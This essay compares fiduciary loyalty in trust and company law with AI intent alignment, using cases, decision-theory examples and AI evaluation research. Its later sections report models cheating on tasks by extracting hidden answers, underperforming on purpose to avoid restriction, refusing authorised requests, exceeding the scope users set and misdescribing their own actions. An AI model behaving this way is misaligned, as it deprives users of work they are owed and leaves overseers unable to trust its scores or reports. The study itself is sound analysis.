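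A narrower difference remains, in the reason for paying attention. Suppose two trustees each order a valuation of a building plot, study it closely and pay the right price. One does it because the price matters to the daughter. The other does it to win her family's confidence, so that nobody will look closely when he sells the trust his own land next year. Both took care over the purchase. If the second trustee was already disloyal when he bought the plot, loyalty requires something of his reasons that care does not, and taking more care would not supply it.

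Most people would probably agree about the schemer. A trustee who studies the valuation only because she is afraid of being sued is a harder case. She considers the daughter's interests in order to stay out of court, which looks like the "further reason" that the shaping account forbids. Galoob and Leib suggest that somebody who acts solely from fear of the law may be acting for the wrong kind of reason. But they want to count the disaffected lawyer as loyal, and she may have no better reason than her salary. They could say that the lawyer took the job for the money but does not think about it when she advises her client, much as a paid referee applies the rules without asking which decision will earn him more. That separates her from a trustee who works out the chance of a lawsuit before every decision. It also means that every director in Spamann's model of liability is always disloyal,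 even one whose conduct is perfect, which a moralist may think obvious but an economist will see as a reason to doubt the theory.

### Motives in the courtroom

Judges see conduct and have to infer motives. When a fiduciary has a conflict of interest, courts take his profit regardless of his motive, as they did in Boardman v Phipps. Both facts suggest that the legal duty of loyalty is about behaviour.

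Galoob and Leib reply that bad intentions can make otherwise innocent conduct wrong even if good intentions don't excuse bad conduct. In criminal law, for example, some offences require no guilty mind, but an attempted crime does. They add that a fiduciary's state of mind affects how seriously courts treat a breach. Elliot Friedman, an Alaskan lawyer, paid himself $15,000 in fees out of settlement money before the claimants had agreed how to divide it. He was right that he would be owed more, he could have covered any demand, and no client lost anything. The court held that he had breached his duty whether or not he knew it was wrong, but it considered his dishonest and selfish motive in deciding how serious the breach was. The case shows that motive affects blame, but not that it distinguishes loyalty from care, because the law also treats reckless carelessness more severely than a slip.

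A better example for them is a lawyer who drops one client to sue him for another. Suppose Alice is handling Claude's estate planning when Pete asks her to bring a lucrative claim against several people, including Claude. Under the professional rules, she may not sue a current client without his consent, but she may sue a former one over an unrelated matter, and she may usually stop acting for a client if it does him no material harm. Together, these rules seem to let her drop Claude and take Pete's case. Many courts forbid this, and one asked whether the lawyer had dropped the old client mainly to represent the new one. The court had to infer the lawyer's motive, but the timing of such a departure usually makes that easy.

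Courts do avoid policing feelings. After a Pennsylvania jury convicted Vinson Washington of murder, he claimed that his trial lawyer hated him. The state's supreme court held that hatred alone did not matter, but that it would if it led the lawyer to sabotage the defence. Washington had to connect the hatred to something the lawyer did, and show that the trial would otherwise have gone differently. So the court considered motive, but only to explain harmful conduct.

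If loyalty is as demanding as Galoob and Leib believe, it is odd that courts so seldom enforce it. Their first explanation is that vague and lofty standards encourage conscientious people to reflect on what they owe, while clear prohibitions deter cynical ones. Their second is that heavy enforcement could defeat its own purpose by leading fiduciaries to act from fear. Either may be true, but together they make the theory hard to test, since strict rules, lax enforcement and close attention to motive would all be consistent with it. Arden's approach in Fassihi's case is more practical, because a judge who cannot tell why Fassihi recommended hard bargaining can still find out whether he told Dehghani about his proposal to Isograph.

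By 2018 Galoob and Leib were also claiming less. They had earlier called the contractarian position conceptually mistaken. In the later article they say a legal system could define loyalty entirely by behaviour, though this would be unwise, and they defend their own account as the best interpretation of existing law and as good policy. They are unsure whether their account supports fiduciary duties for opaque investment software, which does not seem to them to invite betrayal as a human adviser does. This weaker form of the categorical view makes Easterbrook and Fischel's position relevant again, because they can ask whether a duty about how people think is worth what it costs to enforce.

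### A sincere director who deceived his board

In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court decided a case that is almost the reverse of Fassihi's. Francesco Costa chaired Spring Media, the parent of a group that did creative work for fashion and beauty brands. The company and its shareholders had agreed to work in good faith towards a sale by the end of 2019, and the board left the sale to Costa. He believed waiting would bring a much better price. He delayed the sale, kept the other directors out of the process, and misled them into thinking it was on track. Then the pandemic destroyed the prospect of a good sale.

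The trial judge found that Costa had sincerely believed he was acting for the company and its investors. He summarised Costa's attitude as "they will thank me in the long run", and held that Costa had not breached his duty to promote the company's success. The Court of Appeal and a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. Briggs accepted that judges should respect a director's genuine view of what is best for the company, but held that the director must also pursue it in good faith. By hiding his plan from the board, Costa had hidden it from the company. Briggs relied partly on Arden's judgment in Fassihi's case to show that a director's duty to disclose such things is part of the duty of loyalty.

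Costa's deliberation arguably met all three conditions of the shaping account. The company's interests mattered to him, apparently for the company's sake, and he would presumably have sold in 2019 if he had thought that best. Galoob and Leib can still call him disloyal, because they claim only that the conditions are necessary for loyalty, not that they are sufficient. It is harder to call him disloyal on Smith's earlier account, because he acted in what he saw as the company's best interests. Laby's account may do best of the three, because the company had chosen its own end, a sale by a certain date, and Costa replaced it with one he preferred.

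On Briggs's reasoning, the director would have been just as disloyal if he had been right about the price, though the shareholders would have had little to claim from him if the pandemic had never come and a sale in 2021 had doubled their money.

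## An AI system that tries to help and gets it wrong

A court can ask a director like Costa what he was trying to do. Users and developers would like to know the same about an AI system, and many AI safety researchers think that what a system is trying to do can be separated from how well it does it. An assistant that misreads its user's wishes and buys the wrong thing seems to be an easy case for them, because it was trying to help and made a mistake.

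### The wrong dishwasher

In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood imagines a man called Bob who asks his AI agent to find the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. On Greenwood's account, a loyal agent would put Bob's stated interests first. Suppose Bob's agent tries to do that. It has seen him order food for large family dinners, so it concludes that he wants a large capacity and buys the biggest machine he can afford. But Bob lives in one room and wanted a quiet machine.

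This agent is intent-aligned because it is trying to do what Bob wants. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He had in mind a human assistant who tries his hardest but may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about his employer's tastes. Learning more about the employer would make him a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it thinks he likes apples. Millett took a similar view of the servant who loyally does his incompetent best.

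To be aligned under this definition, an agent must also try to find out what Bob wants. It decides whether to ask him by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It may get that judgment wrong too.

Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to software. He thought it would be a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive success, but that doesn't make it people's motive. He also accepted that intent requires some capability, since it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with Bob if it cannot recognise or communicate with him. By 2021, when he explained the idea on the podcast AXRP, he was calling it "intent alignment".

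### Is understanding somebody a skill?

Christiano kept the definition narrow because he thought getting AI systems to try to help was more urgent than making them good at helping, and needed different techniques. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the division on similar grounds. He argued that a system that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

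Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that this definition treats some crucial problems as matters of competence, as if they mattered less. These include learning what people want and protecting their values from manipulation. An AI that sincerely tries to help could still give people power faster than their moral judgment can adapt, or persuade them with moral arguments that are wrong. Bob can return a dishwasher, but if an assistant has changed his values, he may no longer want the old ones back. Christiano conceded that a definition was a bad way to set research priorities, though he still thought the problems were conceptually different. Lawyers can also separate how a mistake is classified from how much it matters, since calling Mothew's mistake careless instead of disloyal did not make it harmless.

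Dai also doubted that the division is clean. He described a system in which an imitation of a well-meaning human puts questions to a superintelligent program. The imitation is not careful enough, and asks something that sets the program working towards a disaster. Shah thought that the imitation was merely incompetent and that the system as a whole had no single motivation. Christiano said that the combined system was not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions.

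The human equivalent is easier to judge because it involves separate people. If a trustee honestly hires a crooked stockbroker, the trustee may have been careless and the broker was disloyal. An AI system has no such obvious boundary between its parts, so whether it failed in intent or in competence depends partly on how we divide it up.

Another critic asked about systems that infer people's preferences from their behaviour and get them completely wrong. Bob's agent made an ordinary mistake when it thought he wanted a large machine. But if it filled his room with forty dishwashers because it concluded that he wanted as many as possible, one could equally well describe it as trying to please him or as wanting dishwashers. The critic concluded that intent alignment depends on how we interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

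### Three machines and a bribe

Decision theory makes the definition more precise. An intent-aligned agent picks the action *a* with the highest E_b[U(a)], where U(a) is the value of the action to Bob, the principal, and E_b is an average weighted by the agent's own beliefs *b*. Those beliefs cover what Bob wants as well as facts about dishwashers. The agent is loyal because it maximises Bob's utility rather than anyone else's, and its competence depends on how accurate its beliefs are.

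Suppose Bob can afford three machines.

| Machine | True value to Bob | Value the agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| A, quiet | 100 | 70 |
| B, large | 80 | 90 |
| C, small and noisy | 60 | 50 |

A loyal agent with these beliefs buys B, and Bob gets 80 when he could have had 100. The loss of 20 is entirely a matter of competence, because the agent already has the right goal.

Now suppose a manufacturer pays to have the agent buy its machine, whatever the agent believes. We can call this a bribe, although the money would presumably go to the developer. If the bribe is for machine C, Bob loses 40. To divide that loss between intent and competence, we can start with an unbribed agent whose beliefs are accurate and add the two faults one at a time. If we add the inaccurate beliefs first, the agent switches from A to B and Bob loses 20. Adding the bribe then moves the agent from B to C, and Bob loses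 another 20. But if we add the bribe first, the agent goes straight from A to C and Bob loses the whole 40, so adding the inaccurate beliefs makes no difference.

| Bribe to buy | Bob's total loss | Split if beliefs change first | Split if goals change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 competence, 0 intent | 20 competence, 0 intent |
| C | 40 | 20 competence, 20 intent | 0 competence, 40 intent |
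| B | 20 | 20 competence, 0 intent | 0 competence, 20 intent |
| A | 0 | 20 competence, minus 20 intent | 0 competence, 0 intent |

The agent bribed to buy B is the most awkward case, because it would have bought B anyway and either fault alone is enough to explain the whole loss. An agent bribed to buy A causes Bob no loss and does better for him than the loyal agent. It would look excellent to anyone who checked only the result, as would a director who gives sound advice for a bad reason.

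We could average the two orders, which would attribute 30 of the loss to the bribe for C and 10 to the beliefs. Economists call this average a Shapley value. It is a fair way to split a bill, but no fact about the agent makes 30 the true figure.

A more useful measure is what Bob would gain if somebody fixed only one of the two faults. If the bribe is for C, removing it gains him 20, while correcting only the agent's beliefs gains him nothing, because the bribed agent ignores them. If the bribe is for A, removing it leaves him 20 worse off unless somebody also corrects the beliefs.

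The example shows that there may be no single correct way to divide a loss between intent and competence, but the two are still different. Similarly, a field's area depends on both its length and its width, which are different measurements even though nobody can say how many of the square metres are due to each.

How much disloyalty harms Bob also depends on how competent the agent would be if it were loyal. Suppose Bob keeps buying appliances, and the manufacturer that bribes his agent makes the best, middle and worst of the three models equally often. The bribed agent gets him an average value of 80. A loyal agent that always picks the middle model also gets him 80, so on average he loses nothing from the bribe. Once the loyal agent learns to pick the best model, it gets him 100, and he loses an average of 20 per purchase from the same bribe.

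### An agent that chooses what to know

The example assumes that the agent's beliefs are fixed, but the agent could have read Bob's old messages before buying anything. Suppose reading them would be a loss of 3 to the agent on the same scale, because its developer has trained it to save computing time. The agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it has misread Bob, in which case he would gain 20 from the check. His expected gain is 5, so the agent will check if it gives his interests full weight, but not if it gives them half weight and counts the gain as 2.5.

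The second agent then buys B, sincerely believing it is the best machine for Bob. If we look only at the purchase, the agent passes the formal test, and we would attribute the loss of 20 to competence. But if we also consider its decision not to check, the loss comes from caring too little about Bob. Fischel and Bradley's argument about shirking therefore applies to knowledge too. Bob's agent withheld effort, much as Ann did when she stayed at home on full pay, and so formed poor beliefs.

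One answer is to apply the test to every choice, including the choice to investigate, as Christiano's account implies. But that requires knowing how sure the agent was. If it had put the chance of a mistake at one in ten, the expected gain from checking would have been only 2, and a perfectly loyal agent would not have checked either. The original agent's overconfidence might also have come from an earlier decision not to learn something.

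Eventually this history leads back to beliefs and habits that the agent acquired in training and never chose. The relevant choice was then the developer's. Lange extends the duty to find things out to developers, who must look for harm building up among their users. If a developer claims that monitoring costs too much, he would have independent reviewers examine its cost estimates. This is sensible, because a developer may profit from not knowing about harm. Lange acknowledges the drawback that watching users more closely gives the developer more power over them.

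### A contract with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that human agents have wants of their own, while an AI's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the AI and its designer should agree. But the designer has to express the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. If that rule differs from what people want, the system and its designer can have a conflict of interest. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

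Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts, which always have gaps. Like the father who set up his daughter's trust, designers cannot foresee everything or spell out everything they do foresee. They also do not know how to make a machine learn certain goals. Errors in rewards are therefore routine. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the same is true of language models, because nobody can specify the right reward for every possible answer to every prompt.

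An honest mistake by the designer can thus give the system a goal that competes with the user's, so that a failure of competence in the designer causes a failure of intent in the system. Employers can cause a similar failure in human agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economics of contracts, in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair. This gives the mechanics a reason to tell customers they need repairs when they don't. It can be better to reward measurable work less strongly, so that agents don't neglect work that nobody can measure, such as an honest diagnosis. If AI training works the same way, rewarding an agent for its measured skill might change what it is trying to do, even though skill and intent are different properties.

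Incomplete contracts work because law and custom help to fill their gaps. Suppose a worker has agreed to carry boxes across a room, and a vase appears in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks round the vase because she knows she might lose money, her job or her good opinion of herself if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult human norms, as the worker does. Easterbrook and Fischel fill gaps with terms the parties would have agreed to, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield rely on a community's existing rules and customs.

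The implied term about the vase gives the worker both knowledge of what people expect and a reason to comply. A robot that breaks the vase might lack either the knowledge or the reason. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield have little need to distinguish these failures, because they call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Their definition is broader than Christiano's and covers biased hiring software and accidental side effects. Like "agency cost", it groups several kinds of failure under one term. That suits the degree view, but it is a choice about how to use a word and does not show that the failures are alike.

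### What behaviour cannot settle

So far we have taken the agent's beliefs and goals as given, but in practice Bob sees only what it buys. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues those goals.

They describe an agent by its reward function R and its planner p. The planner, which contains all the agent's biases and errors, turns the reward function into a policy that specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner and reward function fit the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy, every reward function fits when paired with some planner, because one can choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Even complete knowledge of what an agent would do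 therefore does not rule out any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, which are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One absurd explanation is that the agent wants nothing and behaves as it does anyway. Another is that the agent is perfectly rational and its only goal is to do exactly what it does. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. In Bob's case, the reversed version is that his agent wants him to have the worst machine and keeps failing to bring that about.

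For these results, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, so watching for longer would not help. They also assume that the programming language is "reasonable", which roughly means that it can express steps like reversing a goal in a few words. They admit that one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. And they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, partly because it has to include so much detail about human biases.

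The paper is about machines that try to learn what humans want, so applying it to humans who try to learn what a machine wants is an inference. The theorem still applies because it doesn't depend on the agent being human, but the conjecture applies less readily, since an AI might have fewer or simpler biases than a person.

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which cannot be learned from observation alone. A judge who hears that Fassihi secretly approached his company's supplier uses such assumptions when she infers that he wanted the contract. Developers can examine an agent's instructions, training and internal workings as well as its behaviour. The theorem does not cover that additional evidence, but somebody still has to decide which internal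 process counts as a goal.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced AI's willingness to ask for human input is further evidence of good intent. A badly aligned system has more to lose from being overruled, so it should be more reluctant to ask. But they warn that such a system could ask often when it expects agreement and act alone otherwise. A more capable system would presumably be better at choosing those questions, so this evidence may become less reliable as capability grows.

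### Who owes loyalty to Bob?

Most recent legal proposals place the duties on companies, so they avoid asking what an AI wants. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, argues that the law should treat developers and deployers of AI agents as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. They would have to serve the user's best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, places duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the deployer, though he thinks an AI system can create these duties through the way it talks and the trust it invites. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as "digital fiduciaries" and compares their users to patients who depend on a doctor's expertise.

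If Bob's agent buys the wrong machine because it misread him, the developer may be careless or blameless. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that the law measures an agent's care against that of similar agents, but it is unclear whether we should compare Bob's agent with a shop assistant, a professional buyer or another AI. The loyalty question is easier to frame, because we can ask whether anyone paid to influence the choice.

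*AI Agents and the Law* goes further and suggests training the AI itself to be loyal to its principal, except where that would break the law. It distinguishes loyalty from helpfulness, which is mainly about following directions concisely and efficiently. An agent that secretly favours one manufacturer could be very helpful in this sense and still disloyal. The paper notes that a company can give its agent hidden instructions, which may conflict with what the user asks for. It even treats it as a conflict when a developer's own rules about avoiding harm deprive the user of a benefit. That seems too broad if it includes rules that protect other people, since a lawyer does not betray her client by refusing to mislead a court.

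Legal remedies designed for people may not work on the agent itself. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement can govern agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match. The earlier version of his article, *Governing AI Agents*, notes that legal scholars have emphatically rejected the idea that AI agents act in their own interest. If those scholars are right, the conflicts of interest that matter are the companies'. But the boat that circled for points did not need interests of its own to pursue a different goal from the one its designers had in mind.

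Tests of loyalty also have trouble distinguishing disloyalty from a lack of care. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of 47 scenarios based on fiduciary duties, includes cases in which a model refused a request it had authority to carry out, citing worries about authorisation that the scenario did not justify. The same refusal could come from a loyal model that judges its authority poorly or from one whose training taught it to protect the developer at the user's expense.

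### Three views of the same agent

The legal theorists in this dispute wrote about human fiduciaries and said little or nothing about AI, so applying their views to Bob's agent requires inference.

On the degree view, a bad belief and a bribe are both sources of loss, and there is no reason to expect a sharp line between them. The two ways of dividing the loss of 40 are not a problem for this view, because its defenders only need to know which repair would save Bob the most for its cost. They can still keep separate accounts for intent and capability where that helps, as a firm keeps separate budgets for fraud and training. But they should expect the boundary between intent and capability to be a convention, and to blur when the agent decides how much to find out. The bribe for A is harder for them because it costs Bob nothing today, so they would have to object to what the agent is likely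 to buy for him next year.

The conflict-based version of the categorical view, which bases disloyalty on an unauthorised interest, separates disloyalty from carelessness much more cleanly. An investigator who finds the manufacturer's payment or the hidden instruction can establish disloyalty without knowing what the agent believed, regardless of whether the bribe was for A, B or C. The loyal agent that bought B would pass. But this test does not measure intent alignment. Boardman had a conflict of interest but was trying to help, and an AI could have a harmful goal that nobody paid for.

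Even a conflict of interest can be hard to separate from an AI's judgment. Lange compares AI assistants with financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can change how it pays her without changing what she knows about markets. But a commercial assistant may be trained to optimise the same measure of user engagement that earns its developer money, and the developer's financial interest is then hard to separate from the training objective using current methods. Lange says a developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can, otherwise keep it from influencing the assistant, and stop the activity if neither is possible.

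One could extend the conflict-based view to treat a faulty reward function as the AI's own conflict of interest. Almost every system would then be disloyal, if Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are right that such faults are largely unavoidable. To avoid that result, the theorist would have to say how faulty a reward function must be to count as a conflict, which is a question of degree.

The motive-based version, which locates disloyalty in the agent's aims or reasons, comes closest to intent alignment. It implies that intent and capability are different properties, and that an agent could be loyal at almost any level of competence. It is less helpful to someone who has to tell the two apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that no record of an agent's behaviour, however long, can identify its motive without further assumptions. The example of the agent that did not read Bob's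 messages also shows that a sincere mistake can conceal a poor motive.

Galoob and Leib would probably ask for more than Christiano does, because their definition concerns why an agent is trying to do something as well as what it is trying to do. Suppose an agent tries to find Bob the right dishwasher only because its training rewarded his approval. Christiano can call it aligned, at least for now. Galoob and Leib would ask whether Bob's interests matter to it because they are his, or only as a way to get approval. The two kinds of agent might buy the same machine while Bob gives the ratings, but they would choose differently if the manufacturer started giving them instead.

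## An AI test score that depends on how cheating is counted

Bob could try that switch as an experiment, but most tests of AI systems only record how many tasks a system completes, which depends on both what it can do and what it is trying to do. In June 2026, testers' estimates of one model's capability ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how they counted its cheating.

### How long a task a model can finish

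The hours refer to the model's time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

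Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

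Because a program marks the tasks, a model can sometimes pass without doing the work. METR searches the runs for signs of this, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it altered or removed some because they were easy to cheat on.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

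| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its tasks are too short to measure reliably above 16 hours, and discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. That is why the middle estimate's upper limit exceeds five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

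A smaller example shows how a decision about conduct affects a score for ability. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two, and passes the other five by cheating. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if we discard the five runs. The right figure depends on how many of those five tasks the model could have solved honestly. If it cheats only when it is stuck, it could have solved none of them, and 30 per cent is right. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, it might have solved all five, and 80 per cent could be right. Discarding the runs assumes that the tasks it cheated on were about as hard for it as the rest. So a tester needs some idea of why the model cheats to say what it can do.

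The usual rule treats a model that cheats like a model that can't do the task. This makes sense for a customer who needs working software, since she doesn't get it in either case. It resembles the way the degree view adds up the losses Ann and Carol cause. Somebody worried about computer crime might count the cheating as success, because finding a weakness in a test environment takes skill.

The gap between 11 and 270 hours does not show that conduct and ability are inseparable. METR could calculate three figures only because it had already sorted the runs by whether the model cheated. It could not recover how well the model would have done in the cheating runs had it worked honestly. But it concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research.

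The sorting was based on what the model did, not what it intended. Under METR's definition, a model can cheat without knowing that it is breaking the rules, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. A model that misunderstood which methods a task allowed would resemble the solicitor who honestly assumed that the lender had agreed to the letting. METR (2025) earlier attributed cheating in its tests to misalignment, on the grounds that the models were aware of what they were doing. That is closer to a finding about intent, but it concerns older models.

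### Scores that are too low

A model can also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Sandbagging is the counterpart of shirking, since the model, like Ann, does less than it could. It matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two experiments. In the first, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics but that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. It did worse than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In the second, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did so. That looks like obedience,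 so deliberate underperformance need not be disloyal. The first model, which held back to be useful later, is more like Ann, although the researchers had given it the goal it was protecting.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test whether testers can recognise an underperforming model. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which wasn't told which two, spent 160 hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to show how often testers would fail, and a model trained to respond to a password is only a rough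 stand-in for one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

Unlike the testers, the team that built the models could supply the password and measure how much each model was withholding. Each model was either lacking a skill or hiding it, even though the testers could not tell which. Two things can therefore be different even when they are hard to measure separately. For example, a doctor who asks a patient to squeeze her hand may not know whether a weak grip comes from a weak muscle or a lack of effort, but strength and willingness are still different.

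Defenders of the degree view can say that a distinction has little practical use if testers cannot apply it, just as courts avoid reviewing business decisions they find hard to judge. That is a good reason to treat withheld and missing abilities alike in some tests, whether or not they differ in kind.

After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, both underperforming models recovered their full performance. But the normal models' scores sometimes rose too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Similarly, if a company sent Ann and Carol on a course and both did better afterwards, it could not conclude that both had been idle. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers who want to remove possible underperformance, but warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hold back for other reasons.

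Psychologists have a simpler way to catch people who fake a loss of memory or understanding. Somebody who knows nothing and guesses on 100 questions, each with four possible answers, should get about 25 right. Somebody who gets only five right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform, but the models did not show this pattern, so a score near 25 doesn't prove ignorance. A very low score isn't conclusive either, since a student who learned from a bad textbook may also get most of the answers wrong. As with the theorem on inferring goals from behaviour, the tester has to assume something about how the student thinks.

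The tester also needs a standard of comparison. Ann's shortfall is ten hours a week because she agreed to work 50, but no contract specifies how well a model should do. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that we can only measure sandbagging against a model's ability, which we may not know. Its experiment compares a model's scores with and without a warning that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. A lower score with the warning suggests that the model is holding back, but the comparison doesn't show the model's full ability, because the model may also have held back without the warning.

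### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Another approach leaves the reasons for an error aside and asks whether the model makes the same error every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a system pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong consistently, whereas one that is merely a mess will go wrong in different ways. They divide a model's error into two parts:

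error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error.

Suppose a program values a $100,000 plot of land four times. If it answers $110,000 each time, all the error is bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it alternates between $90,000 and $110,000, its average is right, all the error is variance, and its incoherence is 1. If it alternates between $100,000 and $120,000, its average is $10,000 too high and each answer is $10,000 from the average, so bias and variance contribute equally and its incoherence is 0.5.

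Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually running each model at least 30 times per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions meant to reveal unsafe attitudes. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend is noisy.

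A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If squared bias falls from 100 to 20 while variance falls from 100 to 40, incoherence rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because they chose tasks with known right answers and believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on any of them. The tasks therefore left little opportunity for failures like that of the boat that circled for points. Where training has rewarded the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias will come to dominate, since other sources of error should shrink as models improve.

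The division between bias and variance also does not match the one between intent and competence, as some human agents in earlier cases show.

| | Same error every time | Different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to serve the principal | A solicitor who wrongly believes that old debts need not be reported | A valuer whose honest estimates vary |
| Not trying to serve the principal | An adviser who always recommends hard bargaining in order to wreck the talks | Tammy, the trustee who throws darts |

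Hägele and colleagues score the programming problems by how many automatic checks a model's code passes. A model that passed every check by cheating would have no measured error, and therefore no measured bias or variance.

The measure is more useful for choosing a remedy. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the bias unchanged, so a developer who knows which is larger can tell whether averaging will help. Averaging can't help much when an agent takes actions that nobody can undo. The results also raise a problem for anyone who thinks loyalty depends on an agent's aims. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected. If its answers reflect its aims at all, it may have no settled aim on that subject for a test of intent to find.

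### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

Despite these difficulties, developers give conduct and ability separate scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it began releasing in September 2026, includes a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. The more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

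Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside services when that might be unsafe. It also described its own actions less reliably. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

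OpenAI evidently judged the model's conduct separately from its ability, and gave up a release because of that conduct. Its concern with whether a model stays within its authority resembles the courts' concern with Boardman, who was able and well-meaning but acted without permission. A model that exceeds its authority to finish a user's task may also be trying to help, so the decision does not show that OpenAI can measure intent. A model's false account of its work looks more like Costa's concealment, but the model could also be bad at summarising what it did.

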